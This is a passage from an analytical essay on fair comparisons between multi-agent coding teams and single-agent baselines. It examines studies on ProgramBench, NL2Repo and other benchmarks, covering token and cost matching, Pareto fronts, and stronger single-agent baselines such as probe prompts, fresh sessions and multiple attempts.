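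Kim and colleagues also describe the setups as matched on total reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial. But they report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 13.6 for the most complex team, although the two had similar success rates (46.6% and 45.2%). These figures can all be right only if the team used nearly five times as many tokens as the single agent.

If the teams used more compute on the software tasks, their results there are worse than they look, because they mostly lost to the single agent. It is hard to be sure they did, because the turn counts are averages over all six benchmarks. Extra compute could also explain part of the teams' 28-point gain on financial tasks, which Kim and colleagues attribute to dividing the work.

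Kim and colleagues attribute the losses on SWE-bench Verified to saturation. In their data, teams tend to stop helping once the single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the evidence seems weaker than that. The coefficient for saturation has p = 0.004 in their simpler analysis, but p = 0.105 in a stricter one that allows for results on the same benchmark being related. The coefficient that passes the stricter analysis only links high single-agent scores to high scores in general.

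Chance could also produce a similar pattern. If a single agent gets lucky on 20 tasks, it will score high and the team will fail to beat it, even if the two setups are equally good.

### Matching thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens instead. They tested four models on question answering rather than software tasks. The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and each answer depends on several linked facts. The agents had no tools.

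A single agent received the whole thinking budget for one call. In the main team design, a planner broke the question into steps, a worker handled each step and passed its output to the next worker, and an aggregator wrote the final answer. The workers split the budget, so each got 250 tokens when the budget was 1,000 and there were four steps. Tran and Kiela also tested four other designs, including debate, specialised roles and independent attempts.

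These are the average accuracies over the four models and both sets of questions:

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Planner, workers and aggregator | Best of the five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% |

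The single agent has the highest average at every limit from 500 tokens upwards. Its lead over the best team peaks at 3 points at 1,000 tokens and almost disappears at 10,000. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token row because neither setup can reason usefully with so few tokens.

The 100-token row also shows how an equal token limit can fail to keep compute equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for almost two thirds of the planner-and-workers team's lead over the single agent in that row. With that model, the team scored 65.4% on FRAMES and the single agent scored 36.8%, but Google's API reported an average of 281 thinking tokens for the team and 84 for the single agent. The API treats the requested budget as a guide and has a minimum for some models, so a team that makes several calls may go over the limit several times.

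Gemini's reported token counts were hard to check even when they stayed below the limit. With a limit of 10,000, the API reported that a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent used 1,687 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question. The reasoning text it returned was only about 359 tokens long, almost the same as with a limit of 1,000. Tran and Kiela conclude that the API's count is inflated, but the count may also be right and the returned text may leave out part of the reasoning. In either case, outside researchers cannot tell how much thinking took place, so Tran and Kiela could only match the budgets they requested.

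Open models let researchers count the tokens themselves. With Qwen3-30B and a limit of 100 thinking tokens, every setup used about 100. With a limit of 10,000, the single agent stopped at an average of 1,307 on FRAMES, while the team of independent attempts used 5,571. Both scored 26.3%, so the team used more than four times as many thinking tokens for the same accuracy. The experiment does not show how the single agent would have scored with 5,571 tokens, because nothing made it continue.

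Tran and Kiela did try to get single agents to use more of their budget. In a longer-thinking variant, the prompt asks the agent to identify ambiguities, propose at least two interpretations, choose the likeliest, and then answer. The results varied a lot:

| Model, questions and limit | Single agent | Longer-thinking variant | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MuSiQue, 5,000 | 41.9% | 45.5% | 47.0% |
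| Gemini 2.5 Pro, FRAMES, 1,000 | 68.0% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, MuSiQue, 5,000 | 27.1% | 24.8% | 24.9% |

In the first row, the longer-thinking prompt reduces the debate team's lead from 5.1 points to 1.5 without changing the limit. In the other two rows, it makes the single agent worse. Tran and Kiela's conclusion that single agents match or beat teams therefore depends partly on which single agent is the baseline. They also treat two scores as indistinguishable when their confidence intervals overlap, which is a rough test. A few of the printed intervals do not contain their own scores.

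### Does passing messages lose information?

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do at least as well. It relies on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory according to which processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. The argument has five steps:

1. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages from which a team produces its answer.
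2. The team writes its messages from the same context, possibly with some randomness, so *M* = *g*(*C*). For anyone who already knows *C*, the messages reveal nothing more about *Y*.
3. By the data processing inequality, *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*). Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
4. Someone who has *C* can imitate any method of answering from *M*. They write the messages that the team would have written, then apply the method to those messages, and make errors exactly as often.
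5. The lowest error rate achievable from the full context is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from the messages: *P<sub>e</sub>*(*C*) ≤ *P<sub>e</sub>*(*M*).

For example, if a planner summarizes a long question and leaves out a date, workers who see only the plan cannot recover the date, while a single agent can still read it in the question.

The mathematics is correct, but it does not show which setup does better with a fixed number of tokens, because the proof does not take the number of tokens into account. *P<sub>e</sub>* is the error rate of the best possible method, however much computation it takes. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is a prime number. The number determines the answer, so a message that reads "83 × 97" adds no information in the technical sense, but it makes the question far easier for the recipient. A single agent could also find the factors, but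 the inequality does not show which setup would need less computation to find them.

Step 5 also concerns what an ideal reader could do with the full context, but language models can miss a relevant sentence in a long text or follow a misleading one. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the reasoning text of Qwen3-30B before it answered MuSiQue questions, with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single agent led the planner-and-workers team by 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led by 22.5% to 20.0%.

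Which system did better depended on the type of damage. The team led by about 1 point when 70% of the words were replaced with a mask symbol, but the single agent stayed ahead when 70% of the words were deleted or up to 30 irrelevant sentences were added. Replacing most of an agent's reasoning with random tokens is an extreme test. It supports the idea that teams can help when a single agent loses track of its context, but it does not show how often that happens in practice.

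For software tasks, the larger difficulty is in step 2. Agents that run tools gather new observations, so a subagent may learn something that was never in the single agent's context. On ProgramBench, for example, a subagent might run the reference program on an empty file and discover that it exits with an error code. Its message, *M* = *g*(*C*, *O*), then depends on both the shared context *C* and the new observation *O*, and can contain more information about the right behaviour than *C* does.

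A single agent could run the same command. The observation would then be in its context too, and the inequality would apply again. But the command takes time and tokens, and its output adds to an already long conversation. So for software tasks, it remains an empirical question which setup collects and uses more of the right observations for a given amount of compute.

### Tracking the score as a run proceeds

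In a study published in November 2026, Lyu and colleagues addressed that question without choosing a single budget in advance. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of NL2Repo and ProgramBench, ten per difficulty level. During each run, they saved the agent's files every five minutes, scored each version with the hidden tests, and added up the list price of every model request made by then. Each run therefore produces one curve of score against time and another of score against cost.

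The following table compares the single agent with a team whose lead agent and subagents all use the same model. "Score at $3" is each setup's average score once it had spent $3 per task.

| Tasks and model | Final score, single → team | Uplift | Mean cost, single → team | Cost ratio | Score at $3, single / team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7 → 70.6 | 2.9 | $3.02 → $11.56 | 3.8 | 67.1 / 31.5 |
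| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 → 77.4 | 1.2 | $5.69 → $18.32 | 3.2 | 67.6 / 0.0 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 → 71.0 | 1.5 | $1.77 → $5.52 | 3.1 | 67.9 / 39.9 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 → 84.2 | 4.7 | $5.50 → $14.30 | 2.6 | 76.0 / 1.0 |

The team's final score is about 1 to 5 points higher in every row, but the team costs 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent matches or beats the team. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team takes the lead only after spending about four times what the single agent spends on average.

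By that point the single agent has usually stopped. Lyu and colleagues hold its curve flat at its final score after it declares the task complete, so at high budgets both systems have the same spending limit but the single agent uses less of it. On NL2Repo, the team finishes 2.9 points ahead, but the single agent leaves about $8.50 per task unspent. Some simple changes to the single agent, such as instructing it to do more checking, can raise its score by using part of that money.

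In a smaller test with another product, Lyu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code on ten tasks from each benchmark, once per setup. The results were mixed. On ProgramBench, the team scored 95.5 and the single agent 90.7, but the team cost 3.1 times as much. On NL2Repo, the team scored 90.5 and the single agent 94.4, mainly because on one task the team left out code that the tests needed.

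### When equal time is the better comparison

A developer who needs a working program before a meeting may be willing to pay four times as much to get it sooner. On NL2Repo, Lyu and colleagues' multi-agent team using GPT-5.6 Sol had reached a score of 47.2 after 5 minutes, compared with 16.9 for the single agent. After 20 minutes the team still led, 70.1 to 64.6. The team finished in 19 minutes on average, and the single agent in 27.

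On ProgramBench, the same team had no such advantage. Neither setup passed any tests in the first 5 minutes, and after 20 minutes the single agent was ahead by half a point. The results probably differ between the two benchmarks because of how they test the code. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules that subagents write in parallel can pass straight away. ProgramBench's tests run the finished program, so nothing passes until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The team's lead agent wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for the single agent.

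This also explains the team's score of 0.0 at $3. It had written code by then, but the code did not yet form a program. Cutting off a run at a small budget therefore penalises a setup that integrates its work late, even if the work is good. The cutoff is arguably also unfair because nobody had told the team about the $3 limit. With that information, it might have started fewer subagents or connected the modules earlier. Someone with a real budget of $3 should give both setups that limit before they start, rather than read the scores off longer runs.

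Lyu and colleagues did state a time budget in another experiment, on three hard ProgramBench tasks. Both setups had to keep working until their time ran out, but after 8 hours they could stop if their progress had nearly stopped. At equal cost, the single agent led early, and the team overtook it late on two of the three tasks. On delta, a program for viewing differences between files, the team was clearly ahead. On lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets, the team's lead was within the normal variation between runs. On solar, a compiler, the team stayed behind.

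The team was told that token and API costs did not matter at all, so it had no reason to economize, but it still beat the single agent at equal cost on delta. The experiment used three hand-picked tasks and, in most cases, only one or two runs of each setup, so it shows that a team can win at equal cost but not that teams usually do. The runs were also expensive. The longest team run on delta cost $1,201, compared with $260 for the single agent.

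Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) also provide evidence for teams in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*. They argue that ordinary teams lose much of the benefit of parallel work because agents wait for each other or repeat each other's work. In one Claude Code run they examined, the lead agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents. Their system, DeLM, has no lead agent. Agents take jobs from a shared queue and post findings to a shared log that the others can read at any time.

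On two hard ProgramBench tasks with a fixed limit of 120 minutes, DeLM finished up to 19.9 points ahead of Claude Code and reached Claude Code's final score in half the time. Two tasks are very few, and Mao and colleagues were testing their own system. But a user might really have a 120-minute limit, and a comparison at equal cost would not have shown which system does better within it.

They also tested the built-in team features of Codex and Claude Code on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, with three runs of each:

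| Setup | Tasks solved | Speed compared with the single agent | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, single agent | 71.7% | | $9.01 |
| Codex with subagents | 71.7% | 1.34 times as fast | $25.80 |
| Claude Code, single agent | 81.7% | | $20.31 |
| Claude Code with subagents | 80.0% | Slower | $30.88 |

With subagents, Codex finished faster but cost 2.9 times as much for the same success rate. Claude Code was slower, more expensive and slightly less successful with subagents than without them. According to Mao and colleagues, the subagents repeated parts of the same investigation, and the lead agent added more rounds of testing and review. Working in parallel therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage, even when the systems are compared by time.

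The reported cost of a run can depend on whether the evaluator divides it by tasks or by submissions. With two agents on Codex's harness, DeLM cost $13.65 per task, compared with $9.01 for the single agent. Mao and colleagues also report $6.83 per submission, because each of DeLM's agents produces its own complete solution. The per-submission figure makes the team look cheaper, but a user who wants one working solution still has to pay $13.65, so cost per task is better for most comparisons.

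### The cost-score front

One way to avoid choosing a single budget is to plot each setup's mean score against its mean cost. A setup is a poor choice on these two measures if another setup is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The remaining setups form the Pareto front.

Lyu and colleagues give a simple example in their results on NL2Repo. They also tested a cheaper team, in which GPT-5.6 Sol led subagents that used a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

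| Setup | Mean cost | Final score | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | $3.02 | 67.7 | Yes |
| Team with cheaper subagents | $5.12 | 65.3 | No |
| Team with the same model throughout | $11.56 | 70.6 | Yes |

The cheaper team is not on the front because the single agent scores higher and costs less, even though Luna's tokens cost about a twentieth as much as Sol's. A low price per token therefore doesn't guarantee a cheap team. The other two setups are on the front, and the choice between them depends on how much a 2.9-point difference is worth.

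The front depends on which setups the evaluator includes. If a stronger single agent reached 71 for $5, the expensive team would no longer be on it. Astekin and colleagues compared a larger set of setups, from single queries to multi-agent workflows with six models. Of the 66 configurations on their Pareto fronts, 59 used one agent or none, and only one was a full multi-agent workflow. Most of their tasks were short, such as classifying code or parsing logs, so the result may not apply to building whole programs.

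When both setups are on the front, marginal efficiency gives the price of moving from one to the other:

$$\text{marginal efficiency} = \frac{\text{team score} - \text{single-agent score}}{\text{team cost} - \text{single-agent cost}}$$

The more expensive NL2Repo team scored 2.9 points higher than the single agent (70.6 versus 67.7) and cost $8.54 more ($11.56 versus $3.02), a gain of 0.34 points per extra dollar. The single agent's score rose by 5.4 points between its second and third dollar, but its progress slowed sharply after that, so the fairest comparison would be with what a single agent could gain from another $8.54.

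Any uncertainty about the uplift carries over to the ratio, so if the uplift might be zero, the efficiency might be too. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in cost when the two costs are close, and it stops making sense when the team is cheaper. With Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, two DeLM agents solved 93.3% of the tasks for $17.91 each, while the single agent solved 81.7% for $20.31. The team was better on both measures, but its marginal efficiency is negative, as it would be for a team that cost more and scored less.

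## Strengthening the single-agent baseline

On atlas, a ProgramBench task in which the agent rebuilds a database schema tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing, while a team reached 77%. When Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to explore the reference program before writing any code, it reached 75%. That instruction alone cut the team's lead from 30 points to 2.

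Any uplift splits in the same way. If *T* is the team's mean score, *S*<sub>plain</sub> the ordinary single agent's and *S*<sub>strong</sub> that of a better single agent, then:

$$T - S_{\text{plain}} = (T - S_{\text{strong}}) + (S_{\text{strong}} - S_{\text{plain}})$$

The last bracketed term is the improvement a single agent could have made without teammates. Comparing the team with the ordinary agent counts that improvement as a benefit of using a team.

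Researchers ran into this problem before multi-agent coding teams were common. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared elaborate agents on HumanEval with simple alternatives, such as calling the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the problem's example tests. The simple methods scored about as well, and some of the elaborate agents cost far more. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) published *Agentless*, a fixed procedure that locates the faulty code, drafts several patches and tests them. It fixed 32% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, for about $0.70 each, which was better than the open-source agents of the time.

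Each of the baselines below gives the single agent something that a team often has and a single agent often lacks.

| Baseline | What the tester does | Explanation of the uplift it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Tells the agent to read everything and write a plan before it starts | The team planned more |
| Two-pass | Lets the agent finish, then asks it to review and revise its work | The team took a second look |
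| Team's instructions | Gives one agent the lead agent's prompt without the parts about delegation | The team had better advice |
| Higher reasoning effort | Raises the effort setting until the cost is close to the team's | The team did more thinking |
| Fresh sessions | Clears the conversation at set intervals and continues from the same files | Subagents start with empty conversations |
| Several attempts | Runs independent attempts and submits one, chosen without the hidden tests | The team had more chances to get it right |

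If a stronger single-agent baseline closes the gap with the multi-agent system, one agent can get the same gain without teammates, although the team may have got it differently. A remaining gap is less conclusive, because a different prompt might have closed it.

### Planning first, and a second look

Kim, Kim and colleagues tested two stronger single agents on TeamBench-Mini, a subset of 28 tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash. Their standard single-agent prompt is three sentences long and mostly asks the agent to complete the task. For Solo CoT, they told the agent to read the full specification carefully, create a detailed plan, and then implement it. Solo 2Pass had two phases, one for understanding the specification and one for implementing it.

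| Setup | Mean partial score | Team's lead over it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard single agent | 70.4 | 5.0 |
| Solo CoT | 64.0 | 11.4 |
| Solo 2Pass | 69.8 | 5.6 |
| Full team | 75.4 | |

Neither variant closed the 5-point gap, and Solo CoT more than doubled it. It is hard to know how seriously to take these differences, because with only 28 tasks, each task is worth 3.6 points of the mean. Two tasks dropping from full marks to zero would more than explain Solo CoT's 6.4-point loss. The paper describes the two procedures but gives no exact prompts, costs or confidence intervals for them.

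The TeamBench developers conclude on their website that the team's benefit is structural and that prompting alone cannot recover it. That seems too strong. On their larger set of 155 tasks, with the same model, the team scored only 0.5 points higher than the standard single agent (p = 0.20), so there may be very little benefit to recover. According to the website, the team also makes two to three times as many model calls as the single agent, and a comparison with a single agent making three calls in sequence was still pending.

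The sign-off file, which single agents often forget, may also have contributed to the gap. The tasks the developers wrote typically have about ten checks each. If the partial score counts the sign-off as one of them, an agent that forgets it loses about 10 points on that task. A single agent that forgot it half the time would lose about 5 points on average, as much as the whole gap. Planning more carefully wouldn't necessarily help.

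Kim, Kim and colleagues also argue that the Planner does more than supply a chain of thought for the Executor. They cite a comparison on hard tasks, where an Executor with a Verifier scored about the same as an Executor alone (p = 0.66). Neither setup has a Planner, so the comparison can't show what a Planner contributes.

To run a chain-of-thought baseline, a tester can instruct the agent to list every requirement and write down how to meet and check each one before editing files. The instruction may change very little because current models already reason before acting, so it is worth counting the reasoning tokens the agent uses before its first edit, with and without the instruction.

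Solo 2Pass is not a two-pass baseline in the usual sense, because both of its phases come before the agent has anything to review. A version with a real second look would go as follows:

1. Run the single agent until it declares the task complete.
2. In the same conversation, send a standard message asking it to compare its work with every requirement, try inputs it has not tried before, and fix whatever fails.
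3. Let it run until it stops again, and score the final files, even if the first version would have scored higher.

The request for new inputs matters because an agent that repeats the same narrow checks in a second pass will again conclude that everything works. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard ProgramBench tasks, and in every run the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. The checks were often too narrow. For example, on skeema, a database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a database.

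Some evidence suggests that a proper second look helps. On atlas, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code stopped after an hour with a score of 81.7. When Lyu and colleagues kept asking it to continue, for 4 hours in total, it reached 91.1. When they instead told it to explore the reference program first, it reached 91.5. These are single runs on one task, but the gains are larger than most of those reported for teams.

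### Telling one agent to check more

The two-sentence instruction that helped on atlas begins "Before implementing, probe the reference executable across its whole public interface". The agent has to run every command, option and input format and record the exact outputs and exit codes, then write the program and check every recorded behaviour before finishing. Lyu and colleagues call this instruction the probe sentence and tested it on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks with three generations of one model family.

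| Model | Single agent's score | Team's gain, mean (median) | Probe sentence's gain, mean (median) | Team's cost relative to single | Probe's cost relative to single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +8.8 (+4.9) | +6.7 (+1.3) | 3.8 times | 1.5 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +6.0 (+6.7) | +0.8 (+2.5) | 3.9 times | 1.05 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | +2.8 (+3.1) | −1.5 (−0.8) | 2.8 times | 0.9 times |

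With GPT-5.6 Sol, the sentence recovered about three quarters of the team's mean gain while adding 50% to the single agent's cost, compared with 275% for the team. The median gain was only 1.3 points for the sentence and 4.9 for the team, so a few large improvements account for most of the mean. Atlas alone contributes nearly 2 of the 6.7 points. The sentence therefore recovers most of the team's gain on average, but this is not what a user should expect on any one task.

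With GPT-6.1 Sol the sentence gained nothing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the newer models respond less to a short prompt, or that GPT-6.1 Sol already checks about as much as the task needs. Their logs are useful here because they counted differential tests, commands that run the reference program and the agent's own program on the same input:

| Model | Single agent | Team | Single agent with the probe sentence |
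|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.3 | 17 | 23.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7 | 26 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 56 | 10 |

The instruction made GPT-5.6 Sol check more. It had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked about half as much with it as without it. So the experiment doesn't show whether more checking would close the gap for the two newer models, because neither checked more. Anyone who runs a baseline like this should confirm from the logs that the instruction changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

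I would also be cautious about the idea that teams gain because they check more.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team ran only slightly more differential tests than the single agent (17 versus 15.3) but gained 8.8 points. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it ran three times as many and gained 2.8 points. The number of checks clearly doesn't fully explain the gains, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the count can't be used to tell which parts of the program the checks cover.

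The sentence also did not help in other settings. In dsh, an open-source harness from DeepSeek, it did not raise GPT-5.6 Sol's score on four hard ProgramBench tasks. NL2Repo has no reference program, so the researchers instead told the agent to check every example in the specification. That agent scored lower than the ordinary single agent on all four tasks they tried, while the team scored 6 to 10 points higher on three of them.

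### Giving one agent the team's instructions

A lead agent's prompt often contains good advice about software development alongside its instructions for delegating. To separate the two, a tester can delete everything about starting, messaging and waiting for subagents, and turn each delegated job into a step for the single agent. For example, "Have another agent test each module" becomes "test each module with new inputs after you finish it".

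Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, using all 200 ProgramBench tasks and three runs of each setup. They gave both sides a workflow with three phases: explore and plan, implement, then verify. The single agent carried out all three phases itself. The team's lead agent could delegate in every phase or, in other versions, in only one.

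These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, with teams whose lead agent waits for its subagents to finish:

| Setup | Score | Cost per task | Minutes | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no guidance | 52.1 | $0.24 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Single agent, guided | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 | 22 |
| Team, minimal guidance | 61.8 | $1.28 | 6.5 | 96 |
| Team, delegates every phase | 63.1 | $2.29 | 9.5 | 118 |
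| Team, delegates only planning | 63.4 | $1.12 | 4.7 | 71 |
| Team, delegates only implementation | 59.6 | $0.78 | 4.3 | 44 |
| Team, delegates only verification | 60.0 | $1.07 | 5.0 | 60 |

The team that delegates every phase scores 11.0 points higher than the unguided single agent, but only 5.4 points higher than the guided one. About half of the larger gap therefore comes from advice that a single agent can also follow. The remaining 5.4 points are still a substantial gain, and the experiment was much larger than most, but the team costs six times as much as the guided single agent. Samway and colleagues report that the different team setups cost three to seven times as much as a single agent.

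Delegating only the planning performs as well as full delegation at half the cost. Subagents run the reference program and report what they learn, and the lead agent writes and checks all the code. This is consistent with the atlas example, where a single agent gained 28 points from exploring the reference program first. Planning probably matters so much on ProgramBench because agents have to discover what the program does. Commit0-Lite has 16 tasks that come with a file layout and unit tests. Delegating implementation usually worked better there, although the suite is too small and too easy for firm conclusions.

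Using cheaper subagents made planning even more efficient. A team with GPT-5.6 Sol as lead agent and the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as planners scored 60.1 at $0.40 per task. It beat the guided single agent by 2.4 points for 2 cents more per task, which is some of the best evidence that a team can outperform a single agent at nearly equal cost. When the Luna subagents wrote code instead of plans, the team scored 56.4, below the guided single agent.

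Shared guidance doesn't always produce the strongest baseline. With Claude Opus 4.7, the workflow lowered the single agent's score from about 51 to 49. The best team scored 56, beating the guided agent by 6 points but the unguided one by only about 5. A tester should run both versions of the single agent and use the better one as the baseline.

Lyu and colleagues ran a smaller control of the same type. In their long runs, they told the team to split the program into modules and test each one against the reference program. On delta, the program for viewing differences between files, they gave the same instruction to a single agent with no subagents. The instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after 4 hours. This is reasonable evidence that the team's advantage on delta came from more than its instructions, but they did not run this control on the other two long tasks.

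### Two minutes of work or forty

The uplift of 5.4 points that Samway and colleagues found is several times the 1.2 points that Lyu and colleagues found with the same model on the same benchmark. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Samway and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 200 | 30, ten per difficulty level |
| Harness | A minimal one with a shell and delegation tools | Codex |
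| Reasoning effort | Medium | Extra high |
| Single agent's working time | 2.5 minutes | 39.3 minutes |
| Single agent's cost | $0.38 | $5.69 |
| Team's cost | $2.29 | $18.32 |
| Score, single → team | 57.7 → 63.1 | 76.2 → 77.4 |

The single agent in the experiment by Samway and colleagues does little work, stopping after two and a half minutes and 22 tool calls on tasks that ask for a whole program. Their full team of agents costs less than half as much as the single agent in Codex. Both studies used the same list prices, so the dollar figures are comparable.

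The single agent in Codex scored 62.6 after spending $2, about the same as the $2.29 team in the minimal harness. The comparison is rough because the task samples differ, but it suggests that much of the 5.4-point uplift could come from doing more work rather than from dividing it.

But the length of the single agent's run can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the team's uplift was 1.5 points for GPT-6 Sol, which worked alone for 18 minutes, and 4.7 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, which worked alone for 61 minutes, though a single task contributed 2.5 of the 4.7 points. The harness may also matter, since Codex's own prompts and tools might already provide some of what a team adds in a minimal harness.

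The studies also differ on where teams help. Samway and colleagues mostly saw larger gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues saw them on hard ones. One possible reason, which nobody has tested directly, is that an agent that stops after two minutes leaves even easy programs unfinished, so any extra exploration helps. An agent that works for 40 minutes has mostly finished the easy programs and has room to improve only on the hard ones.

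A higher-effort baseline would help settle the matter. The tester runs the single agent in the team's harness at every effort level the model offers and records the score and cost of each. The level whose cost is closest to the team's becomes the main baseline, and the others go on the same cost-score plot. The next section describes one example, Vals AI's comparison of higher effort with teams. Samway and colleagues kept effort fixed within each comparison, as did Lyu and colleagues.

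Raising the effort setting alone may not be enough. The 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol stopped as soon as a check passed were already at extra-high effort, so an agent can think harder at each step and still stop too early. If the highest setting leaves most of the team's budget unspent, the tester can add the two-pass message and repeat it until the single agent has spent as much as the team. For the minimal harness, the target would be $1.12 per task to match the planning team or $2.29 to match the full team.

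### Fresh sessions

After many hours, a single agent's conversation is full of old attempts and tool output, and the agent may keep returning to the same small problem. Subagents avoid this because they start with empty conversations. To test whether that explains the team's advantage in long runs, Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued the work in two ways. In one, the agent resumed its old conversation, which the product shortened automatically when it grew too long. In the other, they cleared the conversation every 3 hours and the agent continued from the files. They tested both on delta, lightningcss and solar, with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

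In all six cases, the fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour. By the end, the two approaches had similar scores in every case except delta with GPT-6.1 Sol. There, the resumed agent spent an hour testing only syntax highlighting, which its notes listed as the only unfinished item. After six more hours, it had not gained any tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wider range of options, and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour.

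Lyu and colleagues also started a new team from the same code. The team improved the program sooner than the fresh single-agent sessions did, but it cost more. At equal cost, the difference between the team's score and that of the fresh sessions was within normal run-to-run variation with GPT-5.6 Sol, while with GPT-6.1 Sol the team scored about 1.5 points lower. For an existing program, restarting one agent seems to work about as well as bringing in a team at the same cost.

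This doesn't explain every lead. On delta with GPT-5.6 Sol, all the single-agent runs, resumed or fresh, stayed below the original team at equal cost. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team wrote 22 files. Lyu and colleagues think this difference in structure may account for the remaining gap, but they did not test it separately.

To use fresh sessions as a baseline, the tester chooses a restart interval in advance, asks the agent to keep notes in a file, and starts each new session with the original task text and the existing files. The interval should not depend on the hidden tests. Lyu and colleagues restarted the agent when its hidden-test score had almost stopped rising, which works for studying the mechanism, but a user could not have known when to restart.

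A baseline made up of several sessions that pass notes and files to one another closely resembles a team whose members work one at a time. Someone who thinks the main benefit of a team is that each member starts with a fresh context might count this baseline as a team, but anyone who wants to know whether parallel agents are worth paying for should count it as a single agent, because only one session runs at a time.

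### Several attempts and one submission

A team with independent attempts can gain simply because one of them gets lucky. The matching baseline lets a single agent try several times too:

1. Run several attempts, each on its own copy of the starting files, until their total cost is close to the team's. In the study by Samway and colleagues, six attempts by the guided single agent would cost $2.28, almost exactly as much as the full team.
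2. Choose one attempt using only information that the agent is allowed to see.
3. Run the hidden tests on that attempt alone, and count the cost of all the attempts and of the selection.

The selection rule depends on the task. On ProgramBench, an agent could write a few hundred test inputs from the documentation, run them through the reference program and every candidate, and submit the candidate that matches most often. When fixing a bug in an existing project, it can use the project's visible tests and a test that reproduces the bug, much as Agentless does. NL2Repo is harder because the agent has only the specification. It would have to write tests from the specification's examples, which it might misread the same way each time.

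Choosing the winner with the hidden tests is not a legitimate baseline, because it uses the answers to decide what to submit. A developer with a real task has no hidden tests to consult. The advantage can also be large even when all the attempts are equally good on average. For two attempts with scores *a* and *b*, the better score is:

$$\max(a, b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2}$$

Picking the better of two runs raises the average score by half the average difference between them. In the study by Samway and colleagues, two runs of the guided single agent on the same task differed by 6.6 points on average. Using the hidden tests to pick the better run would therefore raise the agent's score by 3.3 points, more than half of the team's 5.4-point uplift, without making the agent any better at writing software.

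With binary scoring, the difference between selecting with and without the answers can be larger still. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time and may make up to three independent attempts. It submits the first attempt that a reviewer approves, or the last if the reviewer rejects all three. If the reviewer is as reliable as the pooled TeamBench Verifiers, which approved 49.4% of failing work and rejected 6.6% of passing work, the success rate rises from 50% to about 64%. With the hidden tests as the reviewer, it rises to 87.5%, a further 23 points that come entirely from seeing the answers.

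The same error can take less obvious forms, such as retrying until the hidden tests pass or reporting the best version saved during a run instead of the last one. It is unfair whichever side benefits. If evaluators select only the single agent's results this way, the multi-agent team looks worse than it is.

Hidden-test selection is valid only as an upper limit on how well selection can work. If a team beats the best of six single attempts at the same total cost, no better way of choosing among those attempts would have matched the team. If the team doesn't beat it, the tester has learned little, because no real selection rule would choose as well as the hidden tests do.

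### How much tuning is fair

Since one added sentence turns on the team of agents in Codex, it seems reasonable to allow the single agent one extra sentence too. Beyond that, there is no natural place to stop, because a researcher can always try another prompt. People who build a team of agents usually put much more work into it than into the single agent they compare it with.

The study by Samway and colleagues is careful in many ways, but they ran 20 versions of the team with GPT-5.6 Sol as the lead agent and only two versions of the single agent. The team versions varied the guidance, the subagents' model and whether the lead agent waits. They also used all 200 tasks to find the best team designs, which left none for testing those designs on new tasks. The resulting bias is probably small, since the average score over 200 tasks had a standard deviation of less than a point between runs.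 The lack of a similar effort to improve the single agent is a bigger concern.

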